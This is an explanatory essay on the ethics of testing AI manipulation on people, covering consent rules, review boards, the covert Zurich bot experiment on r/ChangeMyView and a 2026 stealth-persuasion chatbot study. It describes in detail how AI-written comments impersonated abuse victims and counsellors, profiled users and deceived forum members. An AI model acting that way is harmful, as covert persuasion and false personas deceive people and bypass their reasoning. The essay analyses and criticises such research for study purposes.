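# Ethical and Safety Safeguards in AI Manipulation Research with Human Participants

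## What a manipulation evaluation is and the rules for research on people

People now ask conversational AI systems for advice on money, health, politics and shopping, and some of that advice changes what they do. A manipulation evaluation tests whether, how often and how effectively an AI system manipulates people. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and academic researchers run them to learn more generally how machines influence people. The ethical rules for this work come from medical trials and psychology experiments, and they fit some parts of manipulation research better than others.

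### Persuasion, manipulation, propensity and efficacy

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, including honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning, for example by deceit or induced fear. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, make much the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

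Suppose a man buying a washing machine asks the shop's chatbot whether to pay £90 for an extended warranty. The chatbot replies that one in three machines of this model breaks down within five years and that a typical repair costs £300. If the figures are true, this is honest persuasion, because he can check them, work out whether the warranty is worth the price, and decide. If the chatbot instead falsely tells him that the offer ends in ten minutes and dwells on what a burst hose would do to his kitchen, it is manipulating him, even if the warranty is a good buy.

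Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. If researchers read 1,000 warranty conversations and find false deadlines or scare stories in 120 of them, the chatbot's propensity is 12%. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the model, relative to a control group. If 40% of customers who talk to the chatbot buy the warranty, compared with 25% of similar customers who only read a leaflet, its efficacy is 15 percentage points.

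One number can be high while the other is low. A chatbot might invent deadlines all day and fool nobody, or do it rarely and succeed nearly every time. The 15-point efficacy figure also includes extra buyers who were persuaded by the honest repair costs, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their own measure "persuasive efficacy". To isolate the effect of the manipulation, researchers would need another comparison group, whose chatbot argued for the same warranty without manipulation.

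Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does harm as a process, because it disregards a person's ability to deliberate, and that it may also lead to a bad outcome. They use propensity as a proxy for harm in the process and efficacy as a proxy for harm in the outcome.

### Why simulated users cannot settle efficacy

Researchers can measure propensity without recruiting anyone. They send a model a fixed set of prompts, or let it talk to a second model that plays the customer, and count the manipulative tactics in its replies. Several public benchmarks (standard test sets) take a similar approach, including DarkBench, which covers flattery and tricks for keeping users in the conversation, among other patterns.

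Efficacy is harder to test through simulation. When a simulated customer writes that it will take the warranty, a language model has produced text that a customer might write, but no person has changed their mind or spent £90. The researchers still don't know whether real customers would respond that way, which is what they wanted to find out. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their view in response to the attempt, so a test without people cannot detect success. A simulation might in principle be good enough to stand in for people, but showing that it was would take an experiment on people.

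Simulations are still useful for scenarios too dangerous to try on volunteers. Counting manipulative tactics might one day be enough if human studies established a strong link between particular tactics and changed minds. But in Google DeepMind's measurements, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success.

To learn whether a false deadline sells warranties, researchers have to give real people a false deadline. If they explain this beforehand, the volunteers will be on guard and the result will mean little. The more serious an outcome is, the less researchers may bring it about. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers use small or artificial stakes and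 extrapolate to larger ones. An ethical evaluation will therefore tend to miss the cases that Article 5 prohibits.

### The Belmont principles

The US National Research Act of 1974 set up a commission to identify principles for research on people. In April 1979 the commission published *The Belmont Report*, which set out three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commission's members had specific abuses in mind, including Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis so they could follow the disease.

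Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. In most research, this requires voluntary participation with adequate information. Manipulation studies strain the principle more than most, because the treatment being tested interferes with people's judgement. When writing about how researchers recruit people, the commission conceded that nobody can say exactly "where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins".

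Beneficence means avoiding harm, and making the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as the research allows. The commission wanted researchers to ask first whether they need human participants at all, and to cut risks down to those the research needs. In a manipulation evaluation, researchers can use simulated customers to measure how often the chatbot invents deadlines. They need people to find out whether the deadlines work, but those people don't have to lose £90 of their own money.

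Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission warned against selecting people because they are easy to find or because of their "manipulability". This is difficult for manipulation research because fraudsters target people who are easy to manipulate, so those are the people whose susceptibility most needs measuring. The *Belmont Report* asks researchers to turn to less burdened groups first, except where the research bears directly on the condition of the group being studied. A study of fraud against older people can qualify for that exception, but a study of political persuasion that recruited older people because they were easier to persuade could not.

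In a footnote, the commission also declined to make policy on "social experimentation", because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. An experiment on a whole online community arguably belongs to this excluded category.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study, given after the researchers have told them what matters about it. Under US regulations, as set out in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* in June 2026, researchers must tell participants several things, including the research's purpose, duration, procedures and foreseeable risks, how far their records stay confidential, and that they may stop at any time without penalty.

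Manipulation research runs into difficulty when it has to tell participants its purpose. The *Belmont Report* allows researchers to withhold information only if doing so is truly necessary to the goals of the research, hides no risks that are more than minimal, and is accompanied by an adequate plan for debriefing participants, where appropriate, and giving them the results. Researchers may never hide a risk to get someone to take part. They must also distinguish cases in which disclosure would ruin the study from those in which it would only be inconvenient, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully. This last duty can extend to what a chatbot says during the study. If a chatbot gives a participant a false deadline and the participant asks whether it is real, that is arguably a direct question about the research, and a chatbot that repeats the lie has answered on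 the researchers' behalf.

In this field, authorised deception means deception that an ethics committee has approved. In a stricter sense, the participants also authorise it by agreeing beforehand that they may be misled. In the consent form for the warranty study, the researchers might state that they will explain some features only at the end, so participants know that something is being withheld but not what it is. This treats participants with more respect, but it can make the measurement less accurate because people who expect a trick may be harder to fool than ordinary shoppers.

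Debriefing means telling participants after a study what the researchers did to them and why. Corrective debriefing also rebuts the false claims they were given. It would tell the shoppers that the study contained manipulation, and also that the deadline was invented and what the true breakdown rate is. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs have tested whether corrective debriefing works.

The right to stop taking part is different from the right to withdraw data. Someone who does not know about a deception cannot leave because of it. Offering to delete that person's data after the debriefing gives them a late version of the choice they could not make while deceived. Yet the consent requirements in the eCFR contain no general right to deletion. Researchers must explain the consequences of withdrawing where appropriate, and the rest depends on what they promised in their study plan. Once they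 have removed everything that links a record to a person, they cannot find the record to delete it. A study that offers withdrawal after debriefing therefore has to keep some identifying link for a while, which creates a small privacy risk.

### Ethics committees and levels of review

An ethics committee reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and the main federal regulation governing it is the Common Rule. Fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted the rule in 1991, according to *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the Federal Register notice that introduced the present version.

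An IRB has at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review except to provide information. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend a study that departs from the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's senior officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that participants will be selected fairly, and that the consent and privacy arrangements are adequate.

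How closely the board looks depends on the study.

| Level | Which studies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Studies that do not qualify for a lighter level | A majority of the members at a meeting, with a non-scientist present |
| Expedited review | Minimal-risk studies of types on a government list, and minor changes to approved studies | The chair, or experienced members whom the chair picks; they can approve or demand changes, but only the full board can refuse |
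| Exempt | Studies that fit one of the rule's exempt categories | No ordinary IRB review; some studies with identifiable data need a limited check of privacy |

An important standard is "minimal risk", which a study meets if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. This standard is lenient for manipulation research. Shoppers often see false deadlines, so a researcher can argue that one more adds little risk. The argument also gets easier to make as everyday manipulation becomes more common, which seems backwards.

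### The exemption for benign interventions, and waivers of consent

The exempt category closest to manipulation research covers "benign behavioral interventions". Participants must be adults who agree in advance to both the intervention and the data collection, and researchers may collect data only through participants' answers or audiovisual recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. Finally, either the records must not readily identify participants, disclosure of the data must not damage them, or an IRB must have checked the privacy protections.

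The exemption does not cover deception unless participants agree to take part after learning that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purposes of the research.

Recommendations from an advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services, published by HHS (2017), are stricter than the rule's text alone might suggest. They define "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours, all on a single day. In one of the committee's examples, students use a simulated dating app on which each is eventually rejected by a match who is really a member of the research team. Although the students know in advance that the researchers are withholding some of the aims and methods, the committee judged the study not exempt because many students would feel shame and humiliation, even after the debriefing. On this reading, a half-hour warranty conversation with play money could qualify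 for the exemption if participants had agreed to possible deception, but a study in which a chatbot tried to influence people over several weeks could not, because it would not be brief.

Losing the exemption does not rule a study out. It goes to expedited or full review, and there the IRB may waive informed consent altogether if it finds and documents that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
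- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- where they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the work without it in that form;
- the waiver will not harm the rights and welfare of the participants;
- the participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The board can also approve an altered form of consent that leaves out some of the usual items, such as the study's purpose. Altered consent must still meet the general requirements, including that people get the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Many reasonable people would want to know that a chatbot is going to try to manipulate them. Each board has to judge how to reconcile that with an altered consent form, and two boards could well reach different decisions.

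These provisions may change because HHS plans to amend the Common Rule. It argues that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research", a claim that Gill (2026) quotes critically in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*. The plan includes wider exemptions for some low-risk studies and a clearer definition of undue influence, according to a Hebrew article on the proposal (Blizovsky, 2026). In early October 2026, the plan was still a statement of intent, without a full text of the new exemptions.

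### Whom the rules bind

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It does not cover a study that a company pays for itself with no such agency involved, or a foreign university's study without US federal support. State and foreign laws apply separately, and another country's rules may be just as demanding. Many American universities choose to send all their research on people through an IRB, whoever pays for it.

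This leaves out a good deal of AI research. When a privately funded company evaluates its own model on paid volunteers, the company usually decides whether to have an ethics review and who sits on the committee. Google DeepMind, for example, used an internal committee chaired by independent academics. Such a committee may provide scrutiny, but it does not have to meet the Common Rule's requirements on outside members and conflicts of interest.

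The Common Rule covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A shop that tries two versions of its chatbot on real customers just to see which sells more warranties may not be doing research in this sense. Consumer law might stop the shop from lying about a deadline, but no IRB would review the plan. A federally funded academic who wanted to study the same tactic with volunteers and play money would have to satisfy the rule first.

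### Restricted material and aggregate results

The rules described so far protect participants, but manipulation research can also endanger people who never took part. Restricted material is any product of the research that could do harm if released, such as a model trained to persuade, a working scam message or an attack prompt (text written to bypass a model's safeguards).

Ethics committees are poorly placed to deal with this. Under the Common Rule, as published in the eCFR, an IRB should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule's example is an effect on public policy, and a leaked scam script is arguably a more immediate danger. Still, a board could reasonably read the rule as excluding what strangers might do with the script. The Belmont commission thought society at large had to consider the longer-term risks of new knowledge,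 but it did not give that job to review boards. Business Standard's *WHO calls for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research* reports that the World Health Organization thinks oversight of such research may have to extend beyond ethics committees to funders, journals and regulators, among others. For now, researchers and their employers largely decide what to release.

One common answer is to publish only aggregate results, meaning totals, averages or rates over many people or conversations. Researchers have two separate reasons to do this.

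Participants' privacy is one concern. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and a transcript can identify someone even after the researchers have deleted the name. Aggregating the data reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because an average over three people in a small town may still identify one of them.

The other is preventing misuse. Operational detail, such as exact prompts, message texts or targeting methods, would help someone repeat the harmful act. A scam message that a model wrote from scratch contains nobody's personal data but could still do damage if published. A volunteer's conversation with an honest chatbot about a medical condition is highly private but useless to a fraudster. Participants can resolve the privacy problem by agreeing to the release of their own transcripts, but they cannot consent on behalf of the people a fraudster might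 later target with the same script.

Whichever of the two reasons applies, outside researchers who see only the totals cannot check how the team decided that a message was manipulative or whether participants received the protection the paper describes.

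## The Reddit experiment of 2024–2025: testing persuasion on people who had not agreed

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers who gave their affiliation as the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling the people they were arguing with. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive the arguments were to people who did not know they were in a study. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but they did neither while the experiment ran.

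### How the experiment ran

r/ChangeMyView (CMV) is a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion they are willing to reconsider and others argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". These deltas are a public record of people saying they were persuaded, which is hard to find elsewhere.

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*. A language model first screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. Software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three arms:

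- In the generic arm, the models that wrote the replies saw only the post.
- In the personalisation arm, another model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The writing models received these guesses along with the post.
- In the community-aligned arm, the replies came from a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

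In every arm, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and a judge model chose one by knockout tournament. An account with a human-sounding name posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers say one of them read every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

The researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so the accounts could still post but other users could not see their comments (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The other 13 stayed active. Counts of the comments differ. The moderators, the volunteers who run the forum, reported about 1,700, and The Decoder reported 1,783. The moderators later released an archive with Reddit's permission, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026, *How Far Did They Go?*) counted 1,532 comments in it, across 1,515 discussions.

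Many of the comments were written in the voice of invented people. *META*, the CMV Mod Team's (2025) announcement to the forum, listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* added an employee of a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed found a first-person claim to some social, professional or personal identity in 43% of the archived comments. They used a language model to label the comments and checked its labels most thoroughly in a different part of their analysis, so the percentage is approximate. Even so, it amounts to hundreds of comments. A researcher had supposedly read all of them, and either did not notice the false life stories or did not count them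 as harm.

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told the forum's members on 26 April. (Jaidka and Ahmed call the experiment "discontinued", but by their own chronology it had finished before anyone objected.) The moderators' post, 40 days after the researchers' message, was in effect the debriefing. It listed the 13 accounts still active so that people could check whether they had argued with one, but it left out the accounts that Reddit had already removed. Anyone who had stopped reading the forum by then probably did not see the post.

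### What the persuasion figures can show

The draft's main finding is that AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

| Arm | Comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among regular human commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th percentile |
| Personalisation | 18% | 13–25% | 99th percentile |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th percentile |
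| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% | |

The researchers assigned posts to the three AI arms at random, so the arms can fairly be compared with one another. Profiling people from their posting histories, the most intrusive part of the study, raised the success rate by only about one percentage point over replies written without a profile. With around 160 posts in each arm, the study was too small to distinguish a gain of a few points from no gain.

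The comparison with humans is much weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human repliers. They compared the AI comments with ordinary direct replies on the forum, including hasty ones. Each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts, and the median length was 226 words. The AI also replied only to posts that the screening model classified as ones the system could answer, and the researchers do not report whether they screened the human discussions in the same way. They did adjust for how quickly the comments appeared, which matters because early replies may get more attention, and they say the result held.

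Some of the researchers' choices favoured the humans. A human comment got credit for a delta awarded anywhere in the exchange that followed it, whereas the bots seldom posted more than once in a discussion. The ranking in the last column is a fairer test than the raw rates because it includes only people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Compared with the forum's experts, users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, the personalised comments still ranked in the 98th percentile.

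My main worry about such a figure would normally be the sample, and here the sample shrank badly.

The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the draft, but they dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478. Posters who lose interest and delete a discussion probably award fewer deltas than those who stay. If the arms were about equal in size, the 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas. If none of the discarded posts produced any, the AI's overall rate would have been between 6% and 7%, which is more than twice the human rate but far less than six times it. The Decoder's totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments give a rate of just under 8%, though the counting rules may differ.

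The AI comments probably earned deltas more often than the average human comment, but the size of the difference is uncertain. A delta is also a modest outcome. Users award one when they find an argument good enough to shift their view somewhat, on a forum they visit for that purpose, and the researchers did not check whether the shift lasted. Forum members also asked how the team knew that the posters were human.

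The study had no arm in which the AI argued without lying, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from manipulation. Outsiders cannot fully work this out from the archive either, because it does not record which arm or model produced each comment.

The researchers also reported that no user had said they suspected AI was writing the comments, and took this to hint that networks of AI accounts could blend in. This evidence is thin because members may ordinarily have kept such suspicions to themselves. The moderators had to assure them that Rule 3 of the forum did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. Reddit's own systems had also caught most of the accounts, and a spokesperson told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had done so before the researchers disclosed anything.

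### What the ethics committee reviewed

The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the study in April 2024. It was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", and the only one to use bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee judged the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, Retraction Watch reported in *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

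Following the last piece of advice literally would have ruled out the study in its eventual form, because CMV prohibits undisclosed AI comments and Reddit prohibits deceptive impersonation. But the faculty committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, unlike an American IRB's decisions. The university holds that researchers themselves are responsible for what they carry out and publish.

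The researchers described the outcome differently. Their draft and their message to the moderators said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, gave an approval number, and said the committee had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. The two accounts may not directly contradict each other, because a committee can accept that researchers cannot ask for consent beforehand and still want them to tell participants as much as possible. But a reader who sees "approved" in a paper will assume that the researchers met the committee's conditions, and this committee had no power to set any.

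The committee also probably did not review the experiment that took place. According to the moderators, it had authorised arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had mentioned a provision that let them submit a group of studies before settling the details of each. If they used it, the committee gave its opinion on a general idea before the profiling was added. Retraction Watch could not establish whether the researchers had changed their approach because of the committee's advice or for other reasons. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that as a reviewer she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. That seems right, since a committee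 cannot read a language model's comments in advance. It therefore has to rule out kinds of comment, such as claims to a personal history, and require someone to enforce the rule.

It was also unclear whether the study belonged to the university. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it while it ran. Yet it issued a formal warning to the principal investigator. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling of users but could not yet say whether she would have to investigate the university or private individuals. When a project keeps its ethics opinion after its leader has left the institution, nobody is clearly responsible for making sure the team follows it.

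### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that their study was low-risk, that its social value was high, and that it could not have worked with consent.

The researchers told forum members that their work was "controlled" and that malicious actors could already use the same models to manipulate elections or incite hatred, as Engadget reported in *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The bots posted 10 to 15 of the forum's about 7,000 daily comments. The university at first agreed that the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", and argued that the distress in the forum's discussion was itself evidence of harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*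 quotes this exchange in more detail. The study did not follow up with the posters, so neither the university nor the critics could say how many people the comments had upset. But Hurst, who judges low risk by much the same daily-life standard as the US rules, thought the fake trauma therapist probably did not meet it.

The researchers had a better argument, which was that people post on CMV because they want someone to argue with them, so the bots gave them what they had asked for. This makes it less wrong for an undisclosed machine to post a plain, accurate counter-argument, but it doesn't excuse profiling users or making up a rape, which no one had asked for. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely said the users had consented.

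The researchers defended the study's social value by saying that earlier experiments had relied on paid volunteers in artificial settings, who know that they are being watched. That was a real gap in the research. The moderators replied that the study showed nothing new, which goes too far. But the weaknesses in the human comparison do count against the researchers, because a study that exposes people to risk without their knowledge should produce reliable results. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, found the project's scientific quality "more than dubious" and told Swissinfo that bad science is bad ethics.

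The researchers' hardest argument to answer is that consent-based experiments cannot simulate how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them. They have a point, and Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepted in Ho's report that high social value can sometimes justify deception. But this experiment would have been just as realistic if the moderators and Reddit had known about it, because only the posters had to be unaware. Researchers can also recruit people who agree to join a study without knowing exactly what it will do, as a team did for an eight-week chatbot experiment in 2026. This loses some realism, but much less than a laboratory experiment does.

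Even with a justified waiver, the researchers would have had duties after the experiment. Hurst would have required a prompt debriefing and a chance for people to withdraw their data. The researchers planned to disclose the study to the community, but by the time the posters heard about it, the team had already analysed the deltas from their posts and written up the results.

### Who can consent for a forum

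Hurst adds that researchers who work inside a community need permission from whoever has authority over it, a condition with no counterpart in the usual rules on waiving individual consent. The rule began with rural communities, and she also applies it to schools, where a researcher asks the administration before talking to any pupils. She thinks the team should likewise have asked the CMV moderators for permission first.

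The moderators say they would have refused, which may explain why nobody asked them. But a predictable refusal is a reason to change the study or take it elsewhere, and does not make consent "impractical". The moderators were open to research. One of them pointed Retraction Watch to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part, and said the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. They distinguished between observing the forum's data and manipulating its members.

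There are arguments against giving moderators this power. They are volunteers whom the members usually have not elected, and a moderator could block research out of self-interest, for example a study of how fairly moderators treat people. Their permission also cannot replace that of the individuals, just as a head teacher's cannot replace the parents'. But some effects of an experiment like this one fall on people other than the original posters, and would do so even if every poster had signed a consent form. The bots' accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, so many other people read and liked their comments. Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would go on trusting that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they did not. The Coalition for Independent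 Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) also counted the groups whom the bots impersonated among the injured parties.

Disputes over community permission also arise when researchers only read posts. A British-led team analysed posts from r/schizophrenia without asking the moderators, whose approval the forum's rules require for all research. The team retracted its paper after complaints, as Retraction Watch reported in *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. The moderators then polled members, who chose to keep the approval rule. The moderators also offered a tag for opting out of research, but nobody used it. This is consistent with many people being content to leave such decisions to moderators, but it could equally mean that few noticed the tag.

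Community rules also change. The University of Pittsburgh exempted a study of posts about partner violence from review in 2020 because the posts were public. The r/domesticviolence forum prohibited collecting posts for research only later, under new moderators. According to *Evaluating website resources shared online amongst women with intimate partner violence experiences*, the university confirmed in 2025 that the researchers had done nothing wrong. This seems a sensible way to treat a rule that was introduced later. The Zurich team had no such excuse, because CMV already banned undisclosed AI and the researchers admitted to breaking that rule.

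### OpenAI's closed test on the same forum

The moderators offered OpenAI's approach as an alternative. OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView to test how persuasive its models were, without posting anything to the forum. In a closed test of this kind, a model writes replies to old posts and hired raters judge how persuasive they are, perhaps alongside replies that people wrote at the time. The raters know they are doing a job, and the original posters never see the model's arguments.

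Such a test avoids nearly everything that people objected to in the Zurich study. It could also have answered some of the same questions, including whether a model is more persuasive when given the reader's age and politics. It would have let the researchers compare human and AI replies to the same posts, which would have been a better comparison than the one they made.

OpenAI's design was more ethical, as the moderators argued, but it does not measure whether arguments change people's minds. A rater who calls an argument persuasive may never have held the view it attacks, so the researchers were right that this design would not have answered their question.

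The closed test also has a smaller consent problem. OpenAI's agreement with Reddit allows it to train its models on the site's content, but the people who wrote the posts were not party to that agreement. They were hoping to hear from other members, not to supply test material. The moderators did not object, which again suggests that they cared most about the manipulation of members.

### Whether to publish the results

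The moderators asked the university to prevent publication. They argued that a published paper would reward the researchers and encourage others to experiment on forums without consent. The university's ethics commission replied that it had no legal authority to stop a paper. It also argued that suppressing this one would be "not proportionate", because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk.

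The university's argument has some merit. Withholding the results would not undo any harm the experiment did. If AI systems are several times as persuasive as people in ordinary online debate, platforms and voters need to know. Publication would also have put the work through peer review, and a reviewer would surely have asked about the 583 missing posts.

However, a rule about publication mostly affects future studies. Academics' careers depend on publishing, so a team that expects to lose its paper has a strong reason to ask permission first. Blocking publication loses the least useful information when the results are weak, as they were here, and it would be harder to defend if an unethical study had found an urgent danger. Even then, the researchers could warn the platform privately without publishing. On balance, the moderators had the better case, though I doubt it applies to every study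 with a consent failure.

The researchers at first defended the study firmly. They then decided for themselves not to publish it, and the university was reporting this by 29 April 2025, three days after the moderators' post. In early May the researchers apologised and promised not to do such a thing again, according to an interview on Alabama Public Radio (2025).

The decision not to publish kept the paper out of journals but did little to keep its findings from the public. The draft had already circulated, and when the researchers withdrew access to it, Retraction Watch posted its saved copy. News reports repeated the figure of three to six times the human rate, generally without mentioning the problems behind it. The claim has therefore spread without peer review, and the researchers, who could supply the missing data, have promised not to publish. The team could have helped by stating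 the known flaws in the comparison, which would not have rewarded anyone.

The moderators and Reddit decided to release the experiment's comments, and no ethics committee took part in that decision. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the released archive and put their labelled version online. They explain that their own institution's review did not apply because the posts were not written by humans and contained no identifying information about any. They argue that ignoring the episode would not reduce the risk from covert persuasion. Secondary work like theirs gives the original team no credit, which answers the moderators' main objection. It does leave over 1,500 persuasive messages, many of them deceptive, available to anyone, but these are probably of little use to a manipulator with access to a current language model.

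### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The university opened an internal investigation, and the faculty's ethics committee announced that it would adopt a stricter review process, including coordinating with online communities before experiments on them. This process addresses the most obvious failure, but it would not by itself make the committee's advice binding or bring a study back for review when its design changes.

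Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, without saying what they would contain. Reddit also said it would improve its detection of fake accounts and, as Marketplace reported in *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), step up efforts to verify that its users are human. An article in Pursuit, *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, asked why Reddit had waited for the moderators' complaint to ban accounts it could already detect, and noted that volunteers still do the work of protecting such forums.

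Other researchers worried about the consequences for their own work. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends independent studies of technology companies, unreservedly condemned the experiment. It also warned that companies have used earlier scandals, such as Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions, to justify shutting out public-interest research while continuing to experiment on users themselves. The coalition asked ethics boards and journals to be more vigilant, and asked regulators to make companies disclose their experiments on the public. Users also appear to want disclosure. Nearly 40% of them value transparency above any other feature of a social media experiment, including its purpose, according to Straub in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*.

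In 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed made the more specific suggestion that future guidelines might require researchers to consult the community and disclose AI authorship, and might prohibit them from impersonating identities in debate forums. A ban on impersonation would have done little to hinder the Zurich study's legitimate aims. But mandatory disclosure would rule out any test of covert persuasion unless people had agreed beforehand to be deceived.

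Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, looked for a technical way around the problem. On open networks such as Bluesky, outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation services, so researchers can change what people see without the company's permission and without planting fake users. Researchers could ask for consent when someone chooses to install their feed. This approach is better suited to studying how ranking or moderation affects people than whether a bot can persuade them, because testing a bot's persuasiveness still requires people to interact with it.

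Experiments without consent have continued on Reddit. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used automated accounts to give awards to users, some under the profile of a bot and others under that of a human fan of the site. The researchers did not obtain informed consent, arguing, as the Zurich team had, that they wanted realistic conditions. They acknowledge a mild deception, since the "human" accounts ran on the same automated procedure as the bot and the reasons given for the awards did not reflect what the users had written. A committee could reasonably treat these undeserved compliments differently from the false account of rape in the Zurich experiment.

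## The eight-week chatbot experiment of 2026: hidden persuasion of recruited participants

The researchers who ran the Reddit experiment argued that nobody could study hidden persuasion realistically in people who had agreed to take part. An experiment from November 2026 comes close to testing that claim. For eight weeks, 3,160 participants used a chatbot supplied by researchers. With some of them, it argued against their view on an economic policy without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale University, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) that the hidden arguments had almost no effect on average.

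### The design and the results

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot, which argued against each participant's earlier view whenever the policy came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 moves someone from the middle of the group to above 64% of it, while a shift of 0.034 moves them to above 51%. On a question with only two possible answers, the open conversation changed the answers of a net total of about 21 people in every 100, and the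 hidden persuasion changed about one.

The average effect of 0.034 standard deviations may really be zero. With equal groups of about 1,050 people, a simple comparison of two averages would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations either way. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to distinguish 0.034 from zero. The experiment provides much stronger evidence against a large average effect. Even 0.12, roughly the top of the unadjusted range, is only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

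The third group makes the small result easier to believe. Similar people moved by 21 points when a chatbot argued with them openly, so the small result is harder to attribute to unusually stubborn participants or to a policy on which nobody changes their mind. The 21-point shift is also about as large as those in earlier work. In the first of two survey experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots moved answers by about 20 points on college fees for illegal immigrants and 14 points on the minimum wage.

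### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

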